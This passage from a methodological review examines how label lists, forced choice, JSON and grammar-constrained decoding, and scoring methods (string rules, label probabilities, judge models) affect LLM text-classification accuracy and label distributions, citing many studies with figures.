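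Explanations did not always reduce accuracy. On rumour stance, they raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 60 to 64 per cent and Falcon7b's compliance from 34 to 55 per cent. Atreja and colleagues don't know what caused the shift towards "neutral". Writing an explanation may have led the model to mention points on both sides before it chose a label, but they did not test this.

Reiter and colleagues found smaller shifts in newer models. When they asked for a confidence score alongside each label, the share of tweets labelled offensive rose by 2.3 percentage points and the share labelled hate speech fell by 1.0. Putting six tweets in each prompt instead of one lowered the offensive share by 5.9 points.

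These averages hide differences between models. Grouping tweets raised the hate speech share for three models and lowered it for four, so a researcher can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. Repeating the same prompt did not reveal the problem, because the median agreement between repeated runs, corrected for chance, was 0.91, where 1 is perfect. Between different task designs with the same model, it was only 0.76.

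### Lists without the right option

In all these tasks the correct label was on the list. In *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed*, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested models on lists without it. One test used multiple-choice questions about stories for primary school children. GPT-4 answered 99 per cent correctly when the right answer was among the options. When "none-of-them" replaced the right answer, GPT-4 chose that option 80 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for people. When there was no hint that all the options might be wrong, GPT-4 identified the problem in 41 per cent of cases, compared with 93 per cent for people.

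The drop was much larger on a set of bank customers' queries with 77 possible intents. GPT-4 classified 69 per cent correctly with the full list, but only 2 per cent when "none-of-them" replaced the correct intent. This result is harder to interpret, because one of the 76 remaining intents may have fitted nearly as well, and Xu and colleagues did not test people on this task.

Some newer small models have the same weakness as GPT-4. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. When "None of the above" was the only valid choice and no other option named the species or breed, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it for about 3 per cent of bird images and 4 per cent of dog images.

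A missing option is most dangerous when it changes the proportions of the remaining labels. If the Mill Road list had only "support" and "oppose", the model would have to give every post about parking fees one of those labels, and the output would not show that the post was about something else. Comparing the output with human labels would not show this either if the annotators had used the same two labels.

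*Beyond Keywords* (2025) compared two lists of labels for detecting prejudice against autistic people. One had "ableist" and "not ableist", and the other added a label for uncertain or irrelevant sentences. Llama-3 and Mistral gave nearly the same labels with both lists. DeepSeek and Gemma-2 were more consistent across repeated runs with two labels, but also labeled more sentences "not ableist". The study recommends the two-label list because it reduces noise. That is reasonable if consistency is the goal, but the extra "not ableist" labels would matter to anyone estimating how common such prejudice is.

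A model given an escape option may use it too readily. In *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok annotate more than 58,000 Bengali social media comments, with instructions to answer "Other", "Neutral" or "No" when a case was unclear. The models marked 1.85 per cent of comments as hateful, compared with 9.2 per cent in a human-calibrated reference. Pramanik and colleagues attribute the gap to the instructions. But all four models received the same instructions, so comparing the models cannot separate the effect of the fallback rule from a general difficulty in recognising hate speech in Bengali.

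An "unclear" label, like the one Törnberg recommends, is safer than a rule that labels unclear cases "No", because researchers can count the uncertain cases and check some by hand.

### Political opinions with and without a list

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that a closed list can change a model's answer. The study used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents choose among four degrees of agreement and disagreement, with no neutral option. Of 12 earlier studies that gave the test to language models, ten used prompts meant to force a choice.

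Röttger and colleagues first gave ten models the propositions and the four options without requiring them to choose one. Four models, including three versions of GPT, never gave a valid answer. The highest rate was 76 per cent, from a version of Mistral 7B. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 63 presented arguments for both sides, 22 argued for one side, and only six were refusals.

Adding increasingly forceful instructions raised GPT-3.5's rate of valid answers to at least 81 per cent but had almost no effect on GPT-4. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instruction but became less compliant when the prompt claimed that the user would lose their job unless the model chose an answer.

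In the final experiment, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B had to write free text, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance on each proposition. GPT-4 classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and matched human judgements in at least 99 per cent of a sample of 200. On 19 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 agreed under most of the multiple-choice templates but disagreed under most of the free-text ones. Mistral did the same on 23, and neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any proposition.

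Such a one-sided pattern suggests a general habit as well as any change in political position. The habit could be agreeing with statements in questionnaires, for example, or disagreeing in opinion pieces. The prompts also differed in more than the list of answers, since the free-text prompts described a situation and the multiple-choice prompts contained the warning about the lost job. The experiment therefore shows that the complete test format can reverse an answer, but not how much of the reversal the list caused.

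Free answers also varied with the wording of the prompt, though somewhat less than multiple-choice answers. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 propositions across ten paraphrases of the multiple-choice prompt and on 13 across the ten free-text prompts. Mistral contradicted itself on 14 and 10, respectively. Röttger and colleagues warn that the greater consistency of free text may just reflect a tendency to disagree in that setting.

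Two studies from 2026 examined free writing by newer models. One of them, *The Neutral Mask*, reports that an instruction-tuned model gave balanced text in response to all 84 open prompts, and argues that the left-wing lean found in earlier work may be an artefact of forced choice. However, it compares its own prompts with other researchers' questionnaires, so the questions differ as well as the format.

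In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), six models wrote about 107 propositions related to the Swedish election. With neutral instructions, GPT mostly produced neutral or ambivalent text on 77 of them, whereas Grok most often wrote in support of the proposition. Some newer models therefore still hedge, and a list without a neutral option would hide this. These studies concern free writing, so they don't show how often a list would reverse a newer model's answer. According to the literature review in *GYROval* (2026), researchers still disagree about the direction of the effect in tests of cultural values.

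### How far the opinion results apply to classification

When a model classifies what a post's author thinks of closing Mill Road, the post limits the plausible answers, and human labels provide a standard for judging them. The model's answers should therefore be more stable than when it is asked for its own opinion of the closure.

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared questions that have a correct answer with questions about opinions and values. For each question, they measured how often a model gave its most common answer across different versions of the prompt. The average was 0.849 for questions with a correct answer and 0.787 for opinion questions.

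Changing the order of the options had by far the largest effect, with averages of 0.485 for questions that had a correct answer and 0.328 for those that didn't. Without that type of change, the averages are about 0.91 and 0.86, so having a correct answer does help, but only modestly. All the questions were forced choice, and those with correct answers tested knowledge and reasoning, so the study is only indirect evidence about labelling texts.

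Röttger and colleagues' results are probably most relevant to posts that express no clear view. A list without "neutral" has no suitable label for such a post, much as the Political Compass has no option for a balanced opinion. There is much less reason to expect a blog format and a label list to produce opposite answers for a post that plainly supports the closure.

*Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (Parikh, 2026) isolates a smaller change in format. Parikh gave each model 31 short requests that have many equally valid answers, such as "Name a tree" and "Pick a word". In one condition the model was told to reply with a single word, and in another it was told to put the word into a JSON field. The format was not enforced, and each model answered every request four times.

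Parikh measured how unusual each answer was by its surprisal, which is roughly $-\log_2 p$ bits when a share $p$ of the other models' answers are the same. An answer that matches half of the others has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one that matches a quarter has 2 bits. Average surprisal fell from 1.80 bits in ordinary chat to 1.58 with JSON. For "Pick a word", the share of the most common answer, "serendipity", rose from 41 to 64 per cent, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36.

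Asking for JSON mostly made common answers more common. The most frequent answer stayed the same in 28 of the 31 categories, and only six models individually changed by a statistically significant amount. But some answers changed completely. For example, Claude Fable 5 named "cerulean" as a colour in all 20 JSON replies and in none of the 20 ordinary replies.

XML had a similar effect to JSON, whereas YAML and CSV had no reliable effect over the full set. Putting the answer in square brackets slightly increased variety. In the 36 models that supported it, enforcing the JSON format during generation reduced average surprisal by only another 0.03 bits, so the narrowing came almost entirely from requesting JSON. Parikh suspects that training models to use software tools is the main cause.

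Parikh points out that less variety does no harm in classification, where only one value is correct. This is true for clear texts. When a post is ambiguous and two labels are defensible, a JSON request could conceivably push the model towards the label it uses most often, which would change the label distribution. The experiment did not test this, and choosing among three labels leaves far less room for variety than choosing among all trees. Whether JSON makes answers less accurate is a separate question, and the evidence on it comes from tasks with correct answers.

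### The case for closed lists

When every model chooses from the same closed list of labels as the human annotators, a researcher can compare label shares across models, years or datasets. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass on similar grounds, arguing that the test's four fixed options miss much of what a model might write but provide a consistent and manageable basis for large-scale comparison.

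Answers chosen from a list are also easy to score. A few lines of code can match a label, whereas Röttger and colleagues needed a second model to classify their free-text answers and two people to check its classifications. When Xu and colleagues gave models no hint that the correct option was missing from the list, the models sometimes answered with a new option, and the researchers had to read the answers themselves.

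A free answer still has to be converted to a label before it can be scored. If a model writes that the author "welcomes the closure but fears for local shops", a judge model or a human reader has to choose between "support" and "neutral", and their preferences become part of the result. With a closed list, the tested model makes that choice itself. In classification with a codebook, the list is part of the task definition, so it seems right to let the tested model apply it.

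This argument is much weaker for opinions, because a questionnaire's options may not match any position the model would express unprompted. It is also weaker for exploratory research, where nobody yet knows which categories the texts need.

Researchers can combine the two approaches. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) had models compare the ideology of two US government agencies in their own words. In a follow-up prompt, the model had to name the more liberal agency based on its own answer, or return "TIE" if neither was more liberal or more conservative. This requires a second request for each comparison, but it keeps the original answer, so researchers can check whether the final label matches it.

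## How JSON and grammar constraints change accuracy

Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether JSON makes a model's answers less accurate, partly because "using JSON" can mean only asking for it in the prompt or also enforcing it with constrained decoding. Experiments published in 2026 measure how much the request and the enforcement each reduce accuracy. Most of these experiments use mathematics and logic problems, so their results apply only partly to labelling posts.

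### The dispute of 2024

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary text with structured formats on five models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B. Their JSON prompts specified one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. For three of the models, they also reported results in JSON mode, a setting meant to guarantee valid JSON. They varied the wording of each prompt and averaged the scores.

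Accuracy often fell sharply on reasoning tasks. GPT-3.5 solved 77 per cent of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K when it answered in text, 49 per cent when the prompt requested JSON and 30 per cent in JSON mode. On Last Letter, where the model joins the last letters of four names, none of the three models scored above 8 per cent in JSON mode. GPT-3.5 put the answer field before the reasoning field in every response, so it answered before reasoning. But when the prompt requested JSON, Gemini 1.5 Flash did as well as it did with text on GSM8K and 12 points better on Last Letter.

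Tam and colleagues concluded that parsing errors were not the main cause of the lower scores. That holds for GPT-3.5, which almost always produced JSON that could be parsed. It is doubtful for Claude 3 Haiku, because 60 per cent of its JSON answers failed to parse and its GSM8K score fell from 87 to 23 per cent.

The classification results looked quite different. The table gives accuracy in per cent for text, then requested JSON, then JSON mode.

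| Task | GPT-3.5 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis, 49 diseases | 44.1 → 55.5 → 51.9 | 41.6 → 60.3 → 84.9 | 12.0 → 23.4 → 22.6 |
| Financial texts, 5 topics | 63.0 → 64.0 → 66.0 | 63.5 → 65.2 → 66.8 | 60.3 → 57.7 → 54.8 |
| Sports sentences, plausible or not | 67.2 → 80.0 → 76.8 | 79.9 → 78.9 → 77.8 | 69.5 → 73.4 → 72.1 |
| Types of stereotype | 72.7 → 70.6 → 78.1 | 68.6 → 70.3 → 67.2 | 65.3 → 39.5 → 74.6 |

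The large gains are mostly in medical diagnosis, where Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode prevented some errors by narrowing the possible answers. With only five financial topics to choose from, no score changed by more than 6 points. Llama's 26-point loss on stereotypes is uncertain because its scores with requested JSON had a standard deviation of 22 points across prompts, and JSON mode gave it its best result. Sclar and colleagues also found that deleting two colons caused huge swings in scores on this task.

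Will Kurt of .txt, a company that works on structured generation, replied in November 2024 with *Say What You Mean*. He blamed the prompts and the use of a second model to extract answers. One JSON-mode prompt for Last Letter contained the instruction "You must use the tool" but did not name a tool, list any fields or mention JSON. With Kurt's new prompt, which described the fields and included a solved example, Llama 3 8B scored 73 per cent without constrained decoding and 77 per cent with it.

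The difference is only six of 150 questions, which is weak evidence that the constraint helps but good evidence that it didn't cause the drop to 8 per cent. Kurt's criticism doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 lost 27 points on GSM8K, however, because those prompts did state the JSON fields.

Both sides tested models that are now obsolete. When OpenAI's software enforced a complete schema, GPT-4o-mini, which Tam and colleagues added later, lost only 3 points on GSM8K and gained 3 on Last Letter. Kurt's method of keeping the prompt fixed and changing only the decoder is still useful.

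### How blocking tokens can change the answer

At each step, constrained decoding sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest:

$$p_{\text{mask}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}[x_t \text{ allowed}]}{\sum_{x'} p(x' \mid x_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}[x' \text{ allowed}]}.$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text so far, and a token is allowed if adding it can still lead to a valid answer. The rule does not depend on how likely the model is to produce such an answer.

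Suppose the permitted labels for a Mill Road post are "support" and "not support". The model's first token is "not" (probability 0.5), "support" (0.3) or "oppose" (0.2). After "not", the next token is "sure" (0.9) or "support" (0.1). The decoder blocks "oppose" at the first step and rescales the other two probabilities, so "not" gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. At the second step it blocks "sure", which leaves "support" as the only continuation.

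| Answer | Model's own probability | Share among valid answers | Probability with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| support | 0.30 | 0.857 | 0.375 |
| not support | 0.05 | 0.143 | 0.625 |
| not sure | 0.45 | – | – |
| oppose | 0.20 | – | – |

The model gave "support" six times the probability of "not support", but masking makes "not support" the more likely output. Nearly all the probability on "not" came from "not sure", and by the time the decoder blocks "sure", it can't go back and change "not". If 100 posts all produced these probabilities and the software sampled its answers, the researcher would count about 63 as "not support" instead of the 14 expected from the six-to-one ratio. If the software always took the most probable allowed token, all 100 would be labeled "not support".

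In a more extreme example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), a model gives equal probability to each of 17 valid strings, only one of which, 00000, begins with 0. Masking produces that string half the time instead of one time in 17.

*Grammar-aligned decoding* is the proposed repair. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, defined it as sampling valid answers in the proportions that the model itself would give them. The next-token rule then needs one more factor:

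$$p_{\text{aligned}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \; c(x_{\le t}),$$

where $c$ is the probability that the model, left alone, would complete the text into a valid answer. In the example, $c$ is 1 after "support" and 0.1 after "not". The weights are therefore 0.3 and 0.05, which restores the ratio of 6 to 1.

Computing $c$ exactly is impractical for a complicated grammar. Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, starts as ordinary masking and estimates $c$ from its own samples. Each time it finds an invalid continuation, it lowers its estimate of $c$ for the text that led there (*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, 2025). *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the mask switched on.

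A short list of labels doesn't need these methods. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) reports that an exact correction is feasible for finite grammars, and three labels form a very small one. A researcher with access to the model's probabilities can use ordinary label-probability scoring, which already compares complete labels. Without that access, the simplest precaution is to choose single-token labels, such as "support" and "oppose".

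This distortion need not reduce accuracy. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, proved that masking cannot lower the probability of the correct answer $y^*$ under certain conditions:

$$p_{\text{mask}}(y^*) = \frac{p(y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t} \;\ge\; p(y^*),$$

where $Z_t$ is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step $t$ on the way to $y^*$. Since each $Z_t$ is at most 1, dividing by them can only raise the probability. If the Mill Road post does support the closure, masking raises the chance of a correct label from 0.30 to 0.375. Grammar-aligned decoding would raise it to 0.857, so in this case masking wastes most of a possible gain without causing a loss.

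The proof assumes that the prompt and the reasoning before the answer stay the same, and that at least one correct answer satisfies the constraint. It also assumes that a right answer in the wrong format counts as an error, so if a scorer would have accepted such answers, blocking them can reduce the score. The proof doesn't cover constraints that change the reasoning, where the largest losses have occurred.

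### The request and the decoder measured separately

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested how much of the accuracy loss comes from masking. Two of them had also worked on grammar-aligned decoding, which is useful only to the extent that masking causes that loss.

The study covered six models with downloadable weights, from 3 to 32 billion parameters, and four commercial models. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The reasoning tasks were 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH-500), 198 graduate science questions with four choices (GPQA) and 500 multiple-choice logic puzzles (ZebraLogic). The models also did writing tasks.

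Lee and colleagues tested each question with a free-form prompt, a prompt that requested a specific format, and the same format-requesting prompt with a grammar enforced by the decoder. The difference in accuracy between the first two conditions measures the effect of requesting the format, and the difference between the last two measures the effect of enforcing the grammar. They accepted correct answers even in the wrong format, so formatting errors did not count as reasoning errors.

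In the six open models, asking for the required format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average. Grammar-constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6 points, although it raised the share of correctly formatted outputs from 56 to 92 per cent. Even an ideal version of grammar-aligned decoding could therefore recover at most those 1.6 points.

The next table shows the average change from free-form accuracy for each model, across the three reasoning tasks and several prompt versions. Grammar enforcement for Claude and Grok was available only for JSON.

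| Model | Free-form accuracy (%) | Format requested | Grammar enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 |
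| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 |

The three newer commercial models lost almost no accuracy when the prompt merely requested a format, and often gained some. On the logic puzzles, the template seems to have helped GPT-5.4 nano and Grok work through the constraints more reliably.

GPT-5.4 nano's loss under enforced grammars came from formats other than JSON. With an XML grammar, its mathematics score fell by 59 points, and it wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" where the answer belonged. With the same prompt and grammar, the older GPT-5 nano scored 87 per cent and GPT-5.4 nano scored 30 per cent. Lee and colleagues think OpenAI trained the newer model mainly on JSON. GPT-5.4 nano was ahead of Qwen3-32B in free form, but this failure put its average with enforced grammars about 4 points below Qwen's.

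Because averages can hide noise, Lee and colleagues tested each combination of model, task, format and decoder separately with McNemar's test, which compares the number of questions that went from right to wrong with the number that went from wrong to right. For the open models, accuracy changed significantly in 76 of 144 combinations, and 72 of those changes were drops. The significant changes occurred in 41 of 48 combinations for mathematics, 28 of 48 for logic puzzles and only 7 of 48 for GPQA.

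Requested formats also lower accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so the data don't suggest that classification would be nearly immune. The published results show an average loss of 3.2 points on GPQA and 3.4 on the logic puzzles, both of which are multiple-choice. The loss is harder to detect on GPQA because it has fewer questions. If a format flips the result on a fifth of all questions, a net loss must be about 6 points to be significant with 198 questions, but only about 4 with 500.

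*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a practical guide from November, reports the opposite division of accuracy losses between requesting JSON and enforcing a grammar. Requesting JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points on three models, while enforcing the grammar lowered it by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from Llama-3.1-8B, an old model. The guide recommends comparing accuracy with and without the constraint on the exact model one intends to use, which seems right given how much the loss varies.

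### Reasoning before formatting

If a format request interferes with reasoning, letting the model reason first should help. Lee and colleagues tried this in two ways. In one, the model answered freely, then put its answer into the format after a second request. In the other, it used a hidden scratchpad before writing its formatted answer.

The two-turn version significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two, with an average gain of 6.8 points. The scratchpad improved accuracy in 43 and worsened it in 11, with an average gain of 9.2 points. The two-turn version is therefore less likely to reduce accuracy, though it roughly doubles the number of tokens. Showing the model the schema or some examples was much less effective.

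Answer length may explain why it works to have the model reason in free text before converting its answer to JSON. Formatted answers were shorter than free ones in 71 per cent of pairs, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Correct answers turned into wrong ones most often when the format made the output much shorter or much longer, and this pattern was almost the same with and without masking. A model that fills in a reasoning field with two sentences may skip steps it would have written out in free text. If those steps are already in the context, the model mostly has to copy the result into JSON.

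Some of the two-turn gain must have another cause. On GPQA, four of the six open models scored at least 4 points higher after the second turn than in free form, and reformatting an answer cannot make it more correct. The second prompt repeats the question, so the models may have corrected mistakes or completed unfinished answers.

### Difficulty relative to the model

In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) argues that JSON lowers accuracy more when a task is close to the limit of what a model can do. Fan tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. On the easy GSM8K problems, JSON changed their scores by at most 4 points. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, Sonnet scored 89 per cent with or without JSON, but JSON lowered Haiku's score from 89 to 53 per cent and GPT-4o-mini's from 62 to 34 per cent.

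The JSON prompt was long and asked for the known values, the approach and a check of each step. To separate the effect of the longer instructions from that of the format, Fan wrote a prose prompt that asked for the same analysis without JSON. Haiku scored 81 per cent with this prompt and GPT-4o-mini scored 54 per cent, so the longer instructions account for about 8 points of each loss and the format accounts for the rest.

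Haiku's result seems to contradict Lee and colleagues, who found no loss for the same model. The schema and the token limit probably explain the difference. Fan's main schema was 1,774 characters long, and the limit of 2,048 tokens cut off 49 per cent of Haiku's JSON answers. With 8,192 tokens, the limit Lee and colleagues used, Haiku's score recovered to 84 per cent. With a light schema containing a single reasoning field, it scored 90 per cent, slightly more than in free form.

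GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing from a higher token limit because it had not run out of tokens. Its score fell as the schema grew, from 58 per cent with the light version to 47 with the medium and 36 with the full. Reasoning first and formatting afterwards recovered 87 per cent of its loss. These results are the best evidence that formatting can interfere with reasoning even when the model has enough tokens for both.

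"Capacity" is still an imprecise explanation. Sonnet and Haiku had the same free-form accuracy on the hard problems, so no one could have predicted from accuracy alone that only Haiku would do worse under a fixed format. Fan notes that Sonnet used about a seventh as many tokens to solve the same problems, which is a plausible sign of spare capacity. But a later rerun of Sonnet with the full schema scored only 60 and 63 per cent, compared with 93 in the original batch. Fan attributes the drop to a change in Anthropic's service, because Sonnet's other scores stayed stable. If that is wrong, the schema can lower Sonnet's accuracy too.

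The evidence for frontier models is also weak. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 96 to 91 per cent on competition problems, a difference of seven questions out of 133 that was not statistically significant. Pooling these problems with GPQA gave a significant result, but Fan chose that analysis after seeing the data. Fan also cites a causal analysis by Yuan and colleagues (2026) that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

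### What applies to short labels

When a prompt says "Return label only", the model writes no visible reasoning that could be shortened, so the main cause of loss in the mathematics experiments is absent. Nguyen and colleagues ran a small test of this situation in which four Qwen models classified film reviews with exactly one word, "Positive" or "Negative". Restricting the decoder to those two words left the accuracy of three models unchanged and raised the fourth from 94.6 to 94.8 per cent. The models evidently gave valid labels already, so the restriction had almost nothing to correct.

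In the same test, accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points when the prompt still asked for "Positive" or "Negative" but the decoder allowed only substitutes such as "Good" and "Disappointing". A researcher could easily cause a similar mismatch by writing "oppose" in the prompt and "against" in the schema.

These were small models on an easy task with two labels. A codebook with many similar categories may require several steps of reasoning, and a schema with only an answer field could then lower accuracy considerably. GPT-4o scored 56 per cent on Fan's hard mathematics problems when it answered in free form, but 17 per cent when the schema had no room for reasoning. Labelling a post is rarely that demanding, and reasoning does not always help. Atreja and colleagues found that asking GPT-3.5 to explain its sentiment labels made them less accurate.

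Low accuracy on a classification task does not necessarily mean the task is near the limit of a model's ability. Fan found the largest losses where accuracy with free-form answers was below 70 per cent. But in Tam and colleagues' experiment, all five models scored between 60 and 70 per cent on the financial topics, and requesting JSON changed their scores by less than 3 points. Many classification errors come from vague categories or inconsistent human labels, and more careful reasoning would not fix those errors.

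For a task like Mill Road, a simple JSON request with a list of single-token labels will probably reduce a recent model's accuracy very little. The risk is greater with small open models, long schemas, labels that share their first token, and formats other than JSON. The share of items given each label may change even when average accuracy doesn't, and none of these experiments compared those shares.

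None of them measured accuracy on a model released since mid-2026 either. Parikh's July test of JSON requests included newer models, but it measured how varied the answers were rather than accuracy. A researcher can fill the gap with a small test that labels a few hundred posts three times, once with a plain one-word request, once with a JSON request and once with the same JSON request plus a grammar. The researcher should report the share of posts given each label as well as the accuracy, and must score all three kinds of output the same way.

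## The same answers scored by rules and by a judge model

A scoring method can make a model look sensitive to its prompt when it isn't. If a new template leads the model to write "The author is in favour" instead of "support", string matching rejects the answer and measured accuracy falls, even though the model classified the post correctly both times. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies arose this way.

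### Twelve templates, two scoring methods

Hua and colleagues tested four small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma-2 9B and Ministral 8B) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks. Three were multiple-choice: ARC-Challenge and OpenbookQA, which contain school science questions, and the much harder GPQA. The other three required free-form answers: NarrativeQA (questions about stories and film scripts), MATH, and SimpleQA (short factual questions). For each benchmark, GPT-4o paraphrased original prompts into twelve templates.

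The rule-based scoring differed between benchmarks. Multiple-choice questions were scored by label probability and NarrativeQA by word overlap, so "Fifty years" earned half credit when the reference answer was "50 years". For MATH, a program extracted the final expression, simplified it and checked whether it was equivalent to the correct one. SimpleQA had no rule-based scorer. In the other condition, Gemini 2.0 Flash acted as the judge model. It received the question, the correct answer and the tested model's response, and judged whether the response matched the correct answer.

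On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy under label-probability scoring ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Under the judge, it averaged 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The paper also gives a range of 0.17 for the judged scores, which must be a mistake, because twelve scores with that range have a standard deviation of at least $0.17/\sqrt{24}$, or about 0.035. Accuracy for Llama and Ministral also varied much less under the judge, while Qwen2's was fairly stable under both methods.

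To see whether templates changed the ranking of models, Hua and colleagues computed Spearman's rank correlation for every pair of templates and averaged the results:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)},$$

where $K$ is the number of models and $d_k$ is the difference between model $k$'s ranks under the two templates. A value of 1 means that the rankings are identical.

| Benchmark | Label probabilities, four open models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
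|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The last column overstates how stable the rankings are for someone choosing among similar models. Swapping two neighbouring models lowers the correlation to 0.80 with four models but only to 0.96 with seven. On ARC-Challenge, the commercial models also scored well above the open ones, so the two groups rarely mixed in the rankings. The fair comparison is between the first two columns, where using the judge raised the correlation on every benchmark, but only to 0.50 on GPQA.

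On MATH, the average correlation was 0.96 under both methods, and the rule-based scores varied about as little as the judged ones. A careful rule can therefore be as stable as a judge. However, the MATH prompts included solved examples, which show a model how to mark its final answer and make that answer easier to extract by rule than it would be in a zero-shot test.

### Probabilities and written answers

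On the multiple-choice benchmarks, label-probability scoring generates no text, whereas the judge model reads a written answer. The improvement could therefore come from using a written answer, from having a model interpret it, or from both. A third condition that scored the written answers with a simple rule would have separated these explanations.

Hua and colleagues' templates were also unusually poorly suited to scoring by label probabilities. Five of the twelve multiple-choice templates ask for a phrase before the label, such as "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction begins with "I", so the probabilities of A, B, C and D at that position are uninformative. Label probabilities are similarly uninformative under many bare prompts. The full templates that Pecher and colleagues used all ended with "Answer:", which a label can follow directly, and their multiple-choice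 scores varied far less.

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often the label with the highest probability as the first token differed from the answer the model wrote. They gave six instruction-tuned models questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and told them to give only a single letter. The two answers still differed on 51 per cent of questions for Llama 2 7B, 35 per cent for the 13B version, 13 per cent for the 70B version, and 9 to 15 per cent for three Mistral models.

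Llama 2 7B scored 34.9 per cent when judged by its first token and 41.0 per cent when judged by its written answer. For the Mistral models, the two scores differed by less than a point. First-token scoring can change how models rank because it lowers the scores of those that start with a polite preamble.

A formatting example in the prompt can distort the label distribution. In a test with opinion survey questions, one template's example ended in "Answer: C", and Llama 2 70B's first-token choice was C about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent under a strict instruction without an example. The model's written answers were spread more evenly, though changing the letter in the example shifted them too.

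Refusals complicate the scoring of written answers. Llama 2 7B refused every MMLU question about moral scenarios, so it scored zero on that subject by written answer but not by first token. Zero is the right score for a user who needs an answer, but it is weak evidence about whether the model could tell the scenarios apart.

A follow-up study gives a better idea of how much prompt sensitivity is left once the written answer is used. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, introduced typos, swapped words and reordered the options, then measured the entropy of each model's answers. Entropy is 0 bits if the model always gives the same answer and 2 bits if it divides its answers evenly among four options. With reordered options, the results were:

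| Model | First token and text differ | Entropy, first token | Entropy, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Scoring by the written answer reduced entropy by about a third in the first three models but did not reduce it in Mistral. Gemma usually began its reply with "Answer:", so the first token could not be the label. Its MMLU score was 30.2 per cent by first token and 50.8 per cent by written answer. Checking the third token instead of the first made Gemma only slightly more stable.

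Hua and colleagues' results for two older models fit this pattern. Scoring with a judge model reduced the standard deviation from 0.141 to 0.018 for Llama 2 7B, whose first token is often misleading, and from 0.039 to 0.010 for Mistral 7B. Much of the large variation under label-probability scoring therefore seems to come from reading the answer from the first token's probabilities instead of from the written answer. But the entropy that remains in the written answers is real sensitivity, at least to the order of options.

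### Errors in reading a written answer

A language model doesn't always identify the chosen option more accurately than a rule does. Wang, Ma and colleagues compared several methods on survey answers. String matching was right 55 per cent of the time, while Mistral 7B was right 35 per cent of the time without examples and 72 per cent with four. After fine-tuning on about 1,000 labelled answers, Mistral 7B was right 99 per cent of the time.

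*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared search patterns, label probabilities and extraction models with human readings of the same answers. Label probabilities agreed more closely with the human readings when the prompt fixed the answer format, so they are safer when the model has been told how to begin its answer.

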